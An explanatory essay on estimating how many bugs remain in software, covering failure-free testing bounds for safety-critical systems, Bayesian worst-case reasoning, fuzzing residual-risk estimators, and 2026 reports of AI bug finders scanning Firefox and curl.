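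The 95% means that a program worse than the bound would pass at most one time in twenty. As with clean reports, the chance that a program is that bad after passing also depends on how likely it was to be that bad before testing.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a test of this kind for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The software was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 emergencies. The target could be this modest because the plant had other defences, including a simpler backup system without software. To show with 99% confidence that it met the target, the software had to handle 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. Engineers defined types of emergency, such as a broken pipe, and varied details such as the size and location of the break.

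### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

Critical systems in civil aircraft must have less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

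The 3/n rule also applies to hours of testing, so showing this rate takes 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would take about 34 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined several ways around this problem. They assumed a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour flights and calculated how long testers would wait, on average, for a single failure.

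One way to shorten the wait is to run the tests faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait is only 16 days. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't be sped up much, and the wait is 1.14 million years. Fitting a curve to past failures doesn't help much either. Butler and Finelli fitted curves to six experimental programs, and by those curves, finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

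Another way is to have three teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If each version failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody.

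Testing cannot show that the versions are independent enough. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two of them would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If the true rate of joint failure were once in ten million hours, a team could test for 100 years and probably never see one. If the team then assumed independence, it would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

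Littlewood and Strigini also derived a rule of thumb for how long a program that has not failed will keep working. Let λ be its failure rate, and suppose that every value of λ seemed equally plausible before testing. After t₀ hours without a failure, the plausibility of each value is proportional to e^(−λt₀). The program survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt), and averaging this over the possible values of λ gives

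t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 91% chance of surviving another 100 hours, a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of surviving another million.

Someone who starts with a better opinion of the program can claim more after testing, but most of the claim comes from that opinion. In one of their examples, an observer tests the program for 1,000 hours and then gives it an even chance of surviving a million hours. To reach that figure, the observer must have put the chance at 46% before the test.

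The aviation software standard relied on good development practice and set no numerical failure rate, because no available method could show that a program met one. Under British nuclear guidelines, engineers could never assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the rest of the plant has to provide any further safety needed.

### What a repair does to the evidence

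Suppose the reactor software fails on its 1,000th demand and its developers fix the fault. The regulator's first idea was to ignore the earlier tests and require the full number of tests again. This seemed cautious because it gave the software no credit for the 999 demands it had handled.

Littlewood and Wright showed that restarting the test from zero after a failure is not always cautious. An early failure suggests that the software is poor, and restarting ignores that evidence. If a team keeps restarting the test, even a program that never improves will eventually pass.

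Their alternative is to pool all the tests and treat the repaired program as no better than the old one. Their Bayesian calculation requires 4,602 demands instead of 4,603 if there is no failure, and 6,635 in total if there is one. The table shows how many more demands the software must then handle without a failure.

| Rule | Failure on demand 1 | Failure on demand 1,000 | Failure on demand 4,602 |
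|---|---|---|---|
| Start from zero | 4,602 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| Pool the tests, 99% confidence in at most 1 failure in 1,000 | 6,634 | 5,635 | 2,033 |
| Pool the tests, 90.2% chance of surviving the next 500 demands | 9,449 | 8,450 | 4,848 |

The last two rules both require 4,602 demands if nothing fails, but they differ greatly after a failure. A 99% bound doesn't account for how bad the program might be in the remaining 1% of cases, while a prediction about the next 500 demands does. Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction, partly because under that rule any failure makes the next test longer than the one before.

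Both pooled rules assume that the repair left the failure probability unchanged. That is pessimistic if the repair worked and optimistic if it introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that there is no limit to the harm such a fault could do. Angluin's schedule avoids this problem by counting only tests of the latest version. With the same target and an overall risk of 1%, the second version would have to pass 5,992 tests in a row.

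### Adding what an expert already believes

Developers usually have some reason to expect a program to be reliable before they test it, such as a simple design or a careful review. A full Bayesian calculation would require them to say how likely every possible failure probability is, which hardly anyone can do. In conservative Bayesian inference, an expert states only what the evidence supports, such as 99% confidence that the failure probability is below some value. The calculation then uses whichever set of beliefs consistent with that statement gives the worst result.

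Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed the method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, partly in response to the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B reactor. The reactor's protection software was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence for this was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable. Some people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of the stricter figure, they could treat the weaker one as certain.

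Before any testing, this reasoning requires extreme confidence. An expert who is 99% sure that the software meets the stricter figure leaves a 1% chance that it is worse. In the worst case, software that misses the figure fails every time, so that 1% alone gives a failure probability of one in 100. To claim one in 1,000, the expert would have to be 99.91% sure that the failure probability is no worse than one in 10,000.

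A few tests can greatly reduce the worst-case chance of failure. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a program fails on at most 0.05% of demands. Without tests, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is 1.05%. After 50 demands without a failure, it is 0.0573%, because a program that always failed would have been caught. The worst remaining possibility is a program that fails about once in 50 demands, since it fails often enough to matter and still has a fair chance of passing the tests. More tests can never bring the worst-case chance below 0.05%, because the expert has not said how far below 0.05% the true failure rate might be.

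The method can also reduce the testing needed. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a driverless car would need 300 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider a company that is already 90% confident of meeting a target a hundred times stricter. Even in the worst case, it would need only 75.5 million miles.

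### Giving credit to an earlier version

Taking what was believed about the old program's failure probability as the starting point for testing a repaired one can be too optimistic once the new program has passed tests. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) found that this can happen even if the repair certainly did no harm. The starting point seems cautious in that case because the new program is at least as reliable as the old one.

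For example, suppose there is a 90% chance that the old program fails once in 100,000 demands and a 10% chance that it fails once in ten. If we use these odds for the new program and it passes 1,000 tests, the bad case is practically ruled out, and the chance of failure on the next demand is one in 100,000. But the repair might have turned the bad case into a program that fails once in 1,000 demands. Such a program is still too unreliable to trust, but it passes 1,000 tests 37% of the time. Allowing for this, the chance of failure on the next demand is about one in 20,000, five times higher.

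The team usually can't be certain that a repair did no harm. Salako and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of harm from how often similar repairs have made similar systems worse. A good record for the old version can then reduce the testing the new version needs, but only up to a point. Beyond that, more evidence about the old version makes the worst case for the new one worse, because the expert hasn't ruled out that the new version is bad in just those cases where the old one was good.

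### The probability that there are no faults

*On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) calls software perfect if it will never fail in a given operating environment. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an expert can assign a probability to it. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) showed why that probability matters when a program will be used very often.

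| System | Uses over its lifetime | Probability of failure per use | Chance of no failure at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection system | 60 | 1 in 1,000 | 94% |
| Critical system in one type of airliner | 3.6 million | 1 in 10 million | 70% |
| Critical system in one model of car | 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 5% |

If the software had a 90% chance of being perfect, the chance of no failure would be at least 90% in every row.

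To see how much this prior belief contributes, suppose a program passes n tests and will then face n demands in use. Let θ be the probability, before testing, that it is perfect. If it is faulty, let u be its chance of getting through n demands without a failure. Given that it has passed the tests, the probability that it fails at least once in use is

(1 − θ)u(1 − u) / (θ + (1 − θ)u)

If u is close to 1, the program rarely fails in use, and if u is close to 0, the tests would almost certainly have exposed it. The worst value lies in between, and there the probability of failure is

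(1 − √θ) / (1 + √θ)

This agrees with a general solution by Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

| Prior probability of perfection | Worst-case chance of failure in use, without tests | Worst-case chance after n failure-free tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.6% |
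| 99% | 1% | 0.25% |

With a 90% prior, the tests cut the risk from 10% to about a quarter of that. Raising the prior from 50% to 90% has a larger effect, lowering the final risk more than sixfold. If the program will face ten times as many demands as there were tests, a 90% prior leaves a risk of 7.3%, so the tests have removed little of the original 10%.

Salako and Muhammad warn that the worst case depends on the claim being assessed. The beliefs that give the worst result for the next demand differ from those that do so for the next 1,000, so an assessor can't calculate the worst case for one demand and extrapolate to 1,000. They also cite work showing that even slight dependence between tests can change the results substantially.

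Some belief that the old system was perfect also helps when a new system replaces it. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, an assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The new system's worst-case failure probability stays at about one in 1,000 however many tests it passes. If the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of having been perfect, passing 10,000 tests lowers the new system's worst-case failure probability to about one in 27,000.

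The belief that a program is probably perfect needs its own evidence. Bertolino and Strigini consider a 90% probability of perfection plausible for a program of a few lines that people have checked very thoroughly. It can also be plausible for a larger program if the claim covers only one kind of failure and a formal proof rules that kind out. For most well-known software, they consider the chance of perfection negligible.

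Ideally, we would estimate the chance that a program has no faults by counting how many similar programs turned out to have none, but hardly anyone collects such data. Even ten successes in ten earlier projects give the eleventh only a 92% chance of success, by a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, and that assumes the new project is similar. The three formally verified distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined all had bugs, so a proof of the core is weak evidence that a whole system has no faults.

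Testing is worthwhile even if a program is probably perfect, because a faulty one may be very faulty. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have revealed it.

### Random use and deliberate attack

A failure probability always belongs to a particular operational profile. If tᵢ is the share of inputs of kind i, and qᵢ is the probability that the program fails on an input of that kind, its overall failure probability is

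p = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + t₃q₃ + …

Failure-free tests bound this sum, but not each qᵢ. If the profile changes, but the inputs within each kind stay the same and no kind becomes more than ten times as common, p can rise at most tenfold, so the bound of 3/n becomes 30/n. There is no such bound for a kind of input that was missing from the tests, such as the very long lists that broke Java's binary search.

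A team can allow for some change by making the tests harder than real use. Salako and colleagues describe tests in which the kinds of input most likely to cause failures appear more often than in practice. A bound from these tests also holds for ordinary use if the team is right about which inputs are difficult.

An attacker changes the profile as much as possible by sending only inputs that make the program fail. Suppose a flaw appears on one input in a trillion. A billion random tests would miss it 99.9% of the time, and the resulting bound of three failures in a billion uses would be correct for ordinary users. But an attacker who finds an input that triggers the flaw can make the program fail every time.

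The only part of the earlier argument that still helps is the probability that the program has no such flaw, and random tests barely change it. If that probability was 50% before the billion tests, it would still be 50.0% afterwards, because a program with the flaw would almost certainly have passed them too. The security of a program under attack depends on how hard its remaining flaws are for an attacker to find, which failure-free random tests do not measure.

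## When a fuzzer stops finding bugs, is the software nearly clean?

Like an attacker, a fuzzer tries inputs that no ordinary user would send. Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning they record which parts of the program each input runs and use that record to choose later inputs.

The tester supplies a few sample inputs, called seeds. The fuzzer picks a seed, changes it at random and runs the program on the result. If the changed input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds. Otherwise, the fuzzer discards it. A checking tool such as AddressSanitizer stops the program whenever it reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, so errors that might have gone unnoticed show up as crashes.

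Coverage feedback lets the fuzzer solve a hard problem in small steps. Suppose a program accepts only files that start with four particular bytes, and checks them one at a time. Random guessing would get all four right about once in 4.3 billion attempts. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that passes the first check, then has to guess only the second byte, and so on. Each byte takes about 256 guesses, so about a thousand guesses are enough if the fuzzer changes the right byte each time.

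A fuzzer makes discoveries quickly at first and then slows down. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. AFL found 4,944 paths (roughly, different routes that inputs take through the code) in the first 12 hours, about 150 more in the next 12, and about 300 more in the remaining six days. None of the 973 million inputs it tried crashed the program.

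### Estimating the unseen from the rare

When a fuzzer finds no crashes, the time since it last found a new path is a very unreliable guide to how rare new paths have become. After 12 hours, AFL had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path. After 24 hours, it had found one just 31 seconds earlier, although Böhme estimated that new paths had become about ten times rarer.

Böhme's estimate comes from ecology. Ecologists who trap insects in a rainforest use the species they have caught only once or twice to estimate how many they have missed. Böhme treats each test input as an insect and each path as a species. If f₁ paths have appeared exactly once in n tests, the chance that the next test shows a new path is about

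f₁ / n

Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a three-letter key that the codebreakers had not seen. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* simulates this problem. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new key in the next message was 802 divided by 2,000, or 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a new key.

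Suppose a fuzzer runs 1,000,000 tests and 20 behaviours appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next test will show a new behaviour is then 20 in 1,000,000, or one in 50,000. If the million tests are put in random order, the last one shows something new only if none of the other 999,999 showed the same behaviour, so its behaviour must be one of the 20. The chance of that is 20 in a million. The chance for the next test is almost the same, since it follows only one more test.

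This also limits the chance that the next test reveals a bug, because a bug that no test has triggered is an unseen behaviour. The bug may be in code that the fuzzer has already run with inputs that didn't trigger it, so Böhme counts a path with a crash and the same path without one as two species. If nothing has crashed so far, this distinction doesn't change the 20, and every crashing species is among the unseen ones. The chance that the next test reveals a new bug is then at most the chance that it reveals anything new, or about one in 50,000.

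The 3/n rule for failure-free tests gives a tighter limit here of three in a million, with 95% confidence. But both figures hold only if future tests resemble past ones. A coverage-guided fuzzer uses each input that triggers new behaviour as a seed for further tests, so a high f₁/n suggests that its future tests may differ from past ones.

### A fuzzer that changes its own odds

When a coverage-guided fuzzer adds a seed, it starts to produce many inputs similar to that seed, and paths that were almost impossible to reach can become likely. Earlier counts then no longer reflect how the fuzzer chooses inputs. Researchers call the resulting error adaptive bias.

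This bias can be large. In Böhme's libjpeg-turbo run, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes. A formula based on the same kind of counts predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Böhme expected the bias to shrink as discoveries become rarer, because the fuzzer then adds fewer seeds. In his tests on six programs, which took 8.2 months of computing in total, the estimates improved as the runs went on.

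*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) proposed two corrections. The Reset estimator counts only behaviours that have appeared exactly once since the fuzzer added its latest seeds. The Mean Local estimator keeps a separate record for each seed and estimates the chance that changing that seed will reveal a new behaviour. It then averages these chances, giving more weight to seeds the fuzzer picks more often.

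Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested both corrections on eight widely used programs. They measured the true chance of a discovery at a given moment by running the fuzzer for as many tests again and counting how many reached new code. Over 24-hour runs, Reset's estimates were too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average, while Mean Local's were too high by a factor of about 70. Overestimates waste computer time, but underestimates are more dangerous because they could lead a team to stop while the fuzzer is still making frequent discoveries.

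Lee and Böhme also removed a second source of error. Fuzzers often count the pieces of code that an input runs, and a single input can run hundreds of them for the first time. In one of Lee and Böhme's examples, the hundredth test enters a part of the program that no earlier test had reached. The number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so f₁/n becomes 10.21, but a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that run at least one such piece, which gives three tests and an estimate of 3%.

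They first compared the new estimator with Good–Turing with coverage feedback switched off, which removes adaptive bias. Across the eight programs, the new estimator's typical error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's. Its error was 50 times smaller than Good–Turing's for the database SQLite but hardly any smaller for the image library libpng. If a team wanted to stop testing SQLite once fewer than one test in 10,000 reached new code, the right time to stop was after about five and a half hours. The new estimate fell below that threshold 20 minutes late, while Good–Turing's was still above it after 24 hours.

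With feedback on, the same idea reduced Mean Local's average overestimate from a factor of about 70 to about 33. The estimate was about two times too high for SQLite and about 600 times too high for the compression library zlib, so the estimates are still far from precise for the kind of fuzzer most people use.

All these methods estimate the chance of reaching new code, and most new code doesn't contain a bug that the fuzzer will trigger. Lee and Böhme also tested four programs with bugs that a fuzzer could find within a day, again without feedback. Even the new estimator's error was between 39 and 348 times the actual chance of finding a bug.

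### Why each new bug costs more than the last

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how much more a fuzzer finds when it runs on more machines. They ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time. But finding even one additional bug in the same time could require twice as many machines, and the next one would require twice as many again. They compare this to collecting baseball cards (quoted in Reid, 2020), where the first few are easy to find but each new one is harder to get than the last.

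Brady and colleagues described a wide, even spread of failure rates, which would produce this pattern because each tenfold increase in testing would expose about as many new bugs as the one before.

Suppose a defender fuzzes a program on 100 machines, and finding each additional bug in the same time requires doubling the number of machines. An attacker who runs the same fuzzer on 1,600 machines for that long will find only about four more bugs. This small gain favours the defender, but the attacker may need only one of those bugs, and the defender would also need 1,600 machines to find all four.

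The attacker's extra machines help much more with bugs the defender can already find. The attacker can find in an hour and a half what takes the defender a day, so any delay in fuzzing new code or releasing a repair is risky. The defender can make up for having fewer machines by starting earlier, since 100 machines do as much work in 16 days as 1,600 do in one, but the defender loses that head start whenever the code changes.

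All of this assumes that the attacker and the defender use the same fuzzer in the same way. An attacker with a better fuzzer or better seeds may easily find bugs that the defender's machines would almost never reach.

### What years of fuzzing find

Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects, usually in a short session every day. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.12 million of these sessions from 878 projects that each had at least a year of data.

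The first session found a bug in 36% of the projects, and the second in 20%. By the 26th session, the share had fallen below 5%. It then stayed close to 2.19% for more than 2,000 sessions, declining only slightly. At that rate, daily sessions on one project would find a bug about eight times a year.

This steady rate could mean that the fuzzers never run out of old bugs, or that developers keep adding new ones. In *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, Zhu and Böhme (2021) examined 23,000 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had reported and found that 77% were regressions, meaning bugs they could trace to the code change that introduced them. A newly added project typically produced two or three reports a day at first, then three or four a week. The chance that a bug was a regression rose from 20% for a project's first bug to 92% after a few hundred reports.

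If the remaining 8% were old bugs, the fuzzers were still finding about one old bug a month, compared with perhaps two a day at the start. So the old code now had far fewer bugs that these fuzzers could find, but the project as a whole did not, because developers kept adding new ones.

Shirai and colleagues found a similar link between bugs and changes in coverage, the share of a project's code that the fuzzer runs. In sessions that found a bug, coverage rose 52% of the time, fell 28% of the time and stayed the same 21% of the time. In sessions without one, it stayed the same 61% of the time. They think coverage probably fell because developers had made large changes to the code, which would explain why falls were also linked to new bugs.

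Median coverage across all projects rose steeply over the first 200 sessions and then more slowly. But within individual projects, the typical correlation between session count and coverage was almost zero. Some of the overall rise may therefore come from differences between projects, because only those that had been in OSS-Fuzz longest had reached the later sessions.

In mbedtls, an encryption library, coverage (the share of lines the fuzzer runs) fell almost continuously over 2,247 reports. The fuzzer kept running about the same number of lines while developers added code it did not run. If the fuzzer stopped finding bugs in such a project, that would be no evidence about whether the added code had bugs.

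### How much code is left to reach?

A fuzzer that has run half of a program's code may still reach the rest, or it may never be able to. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach, and that an efficient way to determine exactly which code is reachable would solve the whole software verification problem. Testers therefore have to estimate which code is reachable.

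One estimate, which the statistician Anne Chao developed for counting species, also uses f₂, the number of behaviours seen exactly twice. If the fuzzer has found S behaviours, the estimated total is

S + f₁² / (2f₂)

Twelve hours into the libjpeg-turbo run, AFL had found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had appeared once and 70 twice. The formula gave an estimated 1,427 paths still to be found, for a total of about 6,370, so AFL seemed to have found 78% of them. After 24 hours, the counts were 95 and 42, the estimated total had fallen to about 5,200, and AFL seemed to have found 98%. But by the end of the week it had found 5,392 paths, more than the total estimated after one day.

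Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that existing estimates of reachable code tend to be too low, perhaps because of adaptive bias. They propose to test a suggested remedy, which is to trust the estimate only once f₁ has fallen to the level of f₂, on the reasoning that coverage feedback then has little more to contribute. By this rule, the 24-hour estimate for libjpeg-turbo was made too early, because f₁ (95) was still more than twice f₂ (42).

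Attanayake and colleagues plan to test the rule in two ways. They will fuzz programs with and without coverage feedback and check whether the two estimates agree when f₁ equals f₂. Agreement would suggest that adaptive bias no longer matters, but both estimates could still be wrong. They will therefore also generate ten artificial programs in which all the code is reachable by design, and compare the estimates with the true total. Each program will get 30 runs of at least a week. They presented the plan at a workshop in February 2026 as a registered report, which describes an experiment before the results are in, so it does not yet show whether the rule works.

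### What the estimates leave out

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, doubts that fuzzing can be used to estimate how many vulnerabilities remain. He argues that it is unclear what to conclude when a fuzzer runs for 300 hours and finds nothing. In his view, fuzzing provides "little to no empirical evidence" about the vulnerabilities it has not found. He rejects capture–recapture because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and because the two searches it compares are not independent.

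Spring's more general argument comes from the theory of computation. He argues that a method that could label each possible state of any program as secure or insecure would also reveal whether the program ever stops running. Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program. Real computers are finite, but a program that uses 3.5 gigabytes of memory has far too many possible states to check. Spring concludes that we should treat the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities as practically unlimited, and put more effort into releasing repairs quickly and building systems that withstand attacks.

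The Good–Turing estimate avoids most of these objections because it estimates only how often one fuzzer will find something new in one program. It needs no second fuzzer, so it doesn't require two independent searches. It counts paths, which a tool can tell apart automatically, so nobody has to decide whether two crashes have the same cause. Turing's result rules out a method that is always right about every program, but it doesn't rule out this kind of estimate. The number of possible states doesn't matter either, for the same reason that a poll of a thousand people works as well in a large country as in a small one. Adaptive bias is a more serious problem in practice.

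Spring is right, however, that this doesn't reveal how many vulnerabilities a program has. Böhme notes that his estimates cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate and errors that its checking tool can recognise. If a fuzzer never produces large files, a bug that only large files trigger cannot affect the estimate. Nor can a bug that only makes the program return a wrong answer, if the checking tool is AddressSanitizer, which does not detect such errors.

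Even for bugs a fuzzer can reach, a tiny chance can be too high for security because the estimate is per test. By 2018, according to Böhme, OSS-Fuzz was running about ten trillion tests a day on more than 50 projects, or up to 200 billion per project. An attacker needs to find a bug only once, and at that rate a bug that appears once in 100 million tests would turn up about 2,000 times a day.

A different critic can also find bugs that the fuzzer never would, however low the fuzzer's estimate has fallen. In 2026, AI bug finders did this on software that had been fuzzed for years.

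## What did AI bug finders find in software that was already heavily tested?

Mozilla had fuzzed its Firefox browser for years and had its own red team before it turned to AI models in early 2026. Working with Anthropic, its engineers first scanned the code with Claude Opus 4.6, and Firefox 148 included fixes for 22 security bugs found this way. They then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released in April, included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that this model had identified. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that just one such bug would have been a red alert in 2025.

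In November OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found another 81 vulnerabilities in Firefox. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated them high severity. OpenAI supplied repeatable tests, so Mozilla's engineers could confirm the flaws without trusting the model. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that the model also showed that 30 known Firefox bugs were more serious than people had thought.

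### Mozilla's case that the bugs will run out

After the 271 repairs, Mozilla argued that defenders could now win. Attackers had long had the advantage because they need only one bug, while defenders have to protect everything. Fuzzers reach some code much better than other code. Expert researchers can reason through the source code to find bugs that fuzzers miss, but they are few and slow. An attacker could therefore spend months looking for one bug that the defenders' fuzzers would never find.

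Mozilla thinks AI is closing this gap. It had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find and Mythos Preview can't. It also hadn't seen the model find a bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It doesn't expect future models to find entirely new kinds of bug, because Firefox's developers built the browser in modules that people can reason about. Mozilla concluded that the defects are finite and that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all".

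Mozilla cautioned in a footnote that if AI writes more of the code, programs may outgrow human understanding, and their bugs may become more complex at least as fast as bug-finding tools improve. Mozilla therefore considers it essential to keep critical software understandable to people.

Any program has a finite number of bugs, so the important claim is that defenders can find them all. Mozilla's evidence for this is about kinds of bugs. A critic that can find every kind can still miss many individual bugs, just as a good proofreader who recognises every kind of spelling mistake can still overlook some in a long book.

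The 81 bugs GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox suggest that this happened there, unless nearly all of them entered the code after April. They also make it unlikely that 271 repairs had brought Firefox close to having no serious bugs. They don't refute Mozilla's forecast, since Mozilla had called the 271 the result of an initial evaluation and said its work wasn't finished.

The drop from 271 to 81 might suggest that few bugs are left. If two equally good searches had found 271 bugs and then 81, the second would have found about 30% as many as the first, so the first would have missed about 30% of the bugs. The total would then be about 387, with about 35 still to find.

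The same calculation gives an impossible result for the two earlier searches. Mythos Preview found twelve times as many bugs as Opus 4.6, which would mean that the Opus 4.6 search left behind twelve times as many bugs as there were to begin with. The number rose because Mozilla had switched to a better critic. A falling count is informative only if the critic and the effort stay the same, and GPT-6 Cyber was a different model from a different company. The counts also aren't directly comparable, because all 81 bugs were high-severity, while Mozilla rated only 180 of the 271 that high.

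Security repairs have so far taken up more of Mozilla's time, rising from about 10% of the Firefox team's engineering effort to 27% in a year, according to a Taiwanese news report, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Ajit Varma, who runs Firefox, is still fairly optimistic because AI lets his engineers repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Google's Chrome team repaired a record 429 vulnerabilities in June.

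### One vulnerability in curl, then dozens

The best public record of what happens after such a scan comes from curl, a program and library for transferring data over networks. Curl has about 176,000 lines of code and some 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes detailed figures on his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

The curl project had used fuzzers and conventional code analysers for years. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI led to 200 to 300 bug fixes. Probably a dozen or more of their findings were vulnerabilities.

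Stenberg never got direct access to Mythos, but someone who had it scanned curl for him, and he received the report on 6 May. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

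According to the report, Mythos found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, which are errors such as using memory after the program has released it. Attackers can sometimes exploit these errors to run their own code. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was much better than earlier AI tools, and he called the excitement about it mostly marketing. But he wrote that these were certainly not the last bugs, and more reports arrived while he was drafting the post.

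The next release, on 24 June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for curl at the time. Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, credits six of them to AISLE, a company whose engineers search code with AI tools. The September release fixed nine more, and the October release fixed another 24.

One of the 24 was high severity, a rating curl had given only twice since 2021 (Stenberg 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Luna Tong at Anthropic found it with the company's new OSS-Scanner, a service that searches important open-source software for security flaws. If a program uploads a file to a malicious server, the server can interrupt the transfer so that curl later uses memory it has already released. The server may then be able to make curl run the attacker's code. Stenberg thinks a successful attack is unlikely, because the upload must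 be about the right size and the computer's memory must be arranged in a particular way. Most attempts would just crash the program.

The curl project then enrolled in OSS-Scanner, and on 5 November it received a report of 45 vulnerabilities. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers judged that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining finding was so wrong that its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described. A month later, OSS-Scanner sent another 25 findings. According to his email newsletter, *Daniel's week* (5 December 2026), Stenberg postponed them until after the release due on 9 December, for which 19 vulnerabilities were already waiting.

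| Date in 2026 | Critic | Claimed | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Claude Mythos, one scan | 5 | 1 low |
| 24 June | All critics, for that day's release | – | 18 (4 medium, 14 low) |
| 2 September | All critics, for that day's release | – | 9 |
| 15 September | Anthropic's OSS-Scanner | 1 | 1 high |
| 14 October | All critics, for that day's release | – | 24, including the high one |
| 5 November | Anthropic's OSS-Scanner | 45 | 5 low |
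| 5 December | Anthropic's OSS-Scanner | 25 | Not yet assessed |
| 5 December | All critics, for the next release | – | 19 pending |

The rows overlap, because the totals for each release include what individual critics found.

### Which flaws did Mythos miss?

A vulnerability found after May counts as a miss by Mythos only if it was already in the code Mythos scanned. Anyone can check this in curl's advisories, which list the affected versions.

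Mythos's clearest miss is a memory-safety flaw that a researcher at Security Research Labs reported in August. Mythos had found no flaws of that kind. According to curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026), the flaw was in every version from 7.44.0, released in 2015, to the June 2026 release. It affects a feature of HTTP/2, a protocol for web traffic that Mythos's report listed among the areas it had covered.

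Another memory-safety flaw, described in curl's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), had been in the code since 2023 and was still in the version released a week before the scan. To trigger it, a program must use a very rare HTTP/2 option, reset the transfer and then close it. AddressSanitizer, the checking tool that many fuzzers use, detects the error as soon as this happens, so the fuzzers had presumably never tried that sequence. AISLE's *CVE-2026-8925* describes a third such flaw in the same version, in which curl could free the same memory twice.

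The high-severity flaw may not have been a miss, because Stenberg did not say when it entered the code.

### Does the age of new finds fall?

On 30 April, a week before the Mythos report, Stenberg proposed a way to tell whether a project is running out of bugs in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026). He reasoned that if the tools find almost everything, the old bugs will soon be gone and developers will be fixing only bugs they introduced recently. The average age of newly found bugs should then fall towards zero, and the number of bug fixes should drop quickly.

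He plotted both for curl, but the age data covered only vulnerabilities because the project doesn't record the age of ordinary bugs. Neither curve had started to fall, and he concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs. He admitted that data from one project provides very weak support for statistical conclusions.

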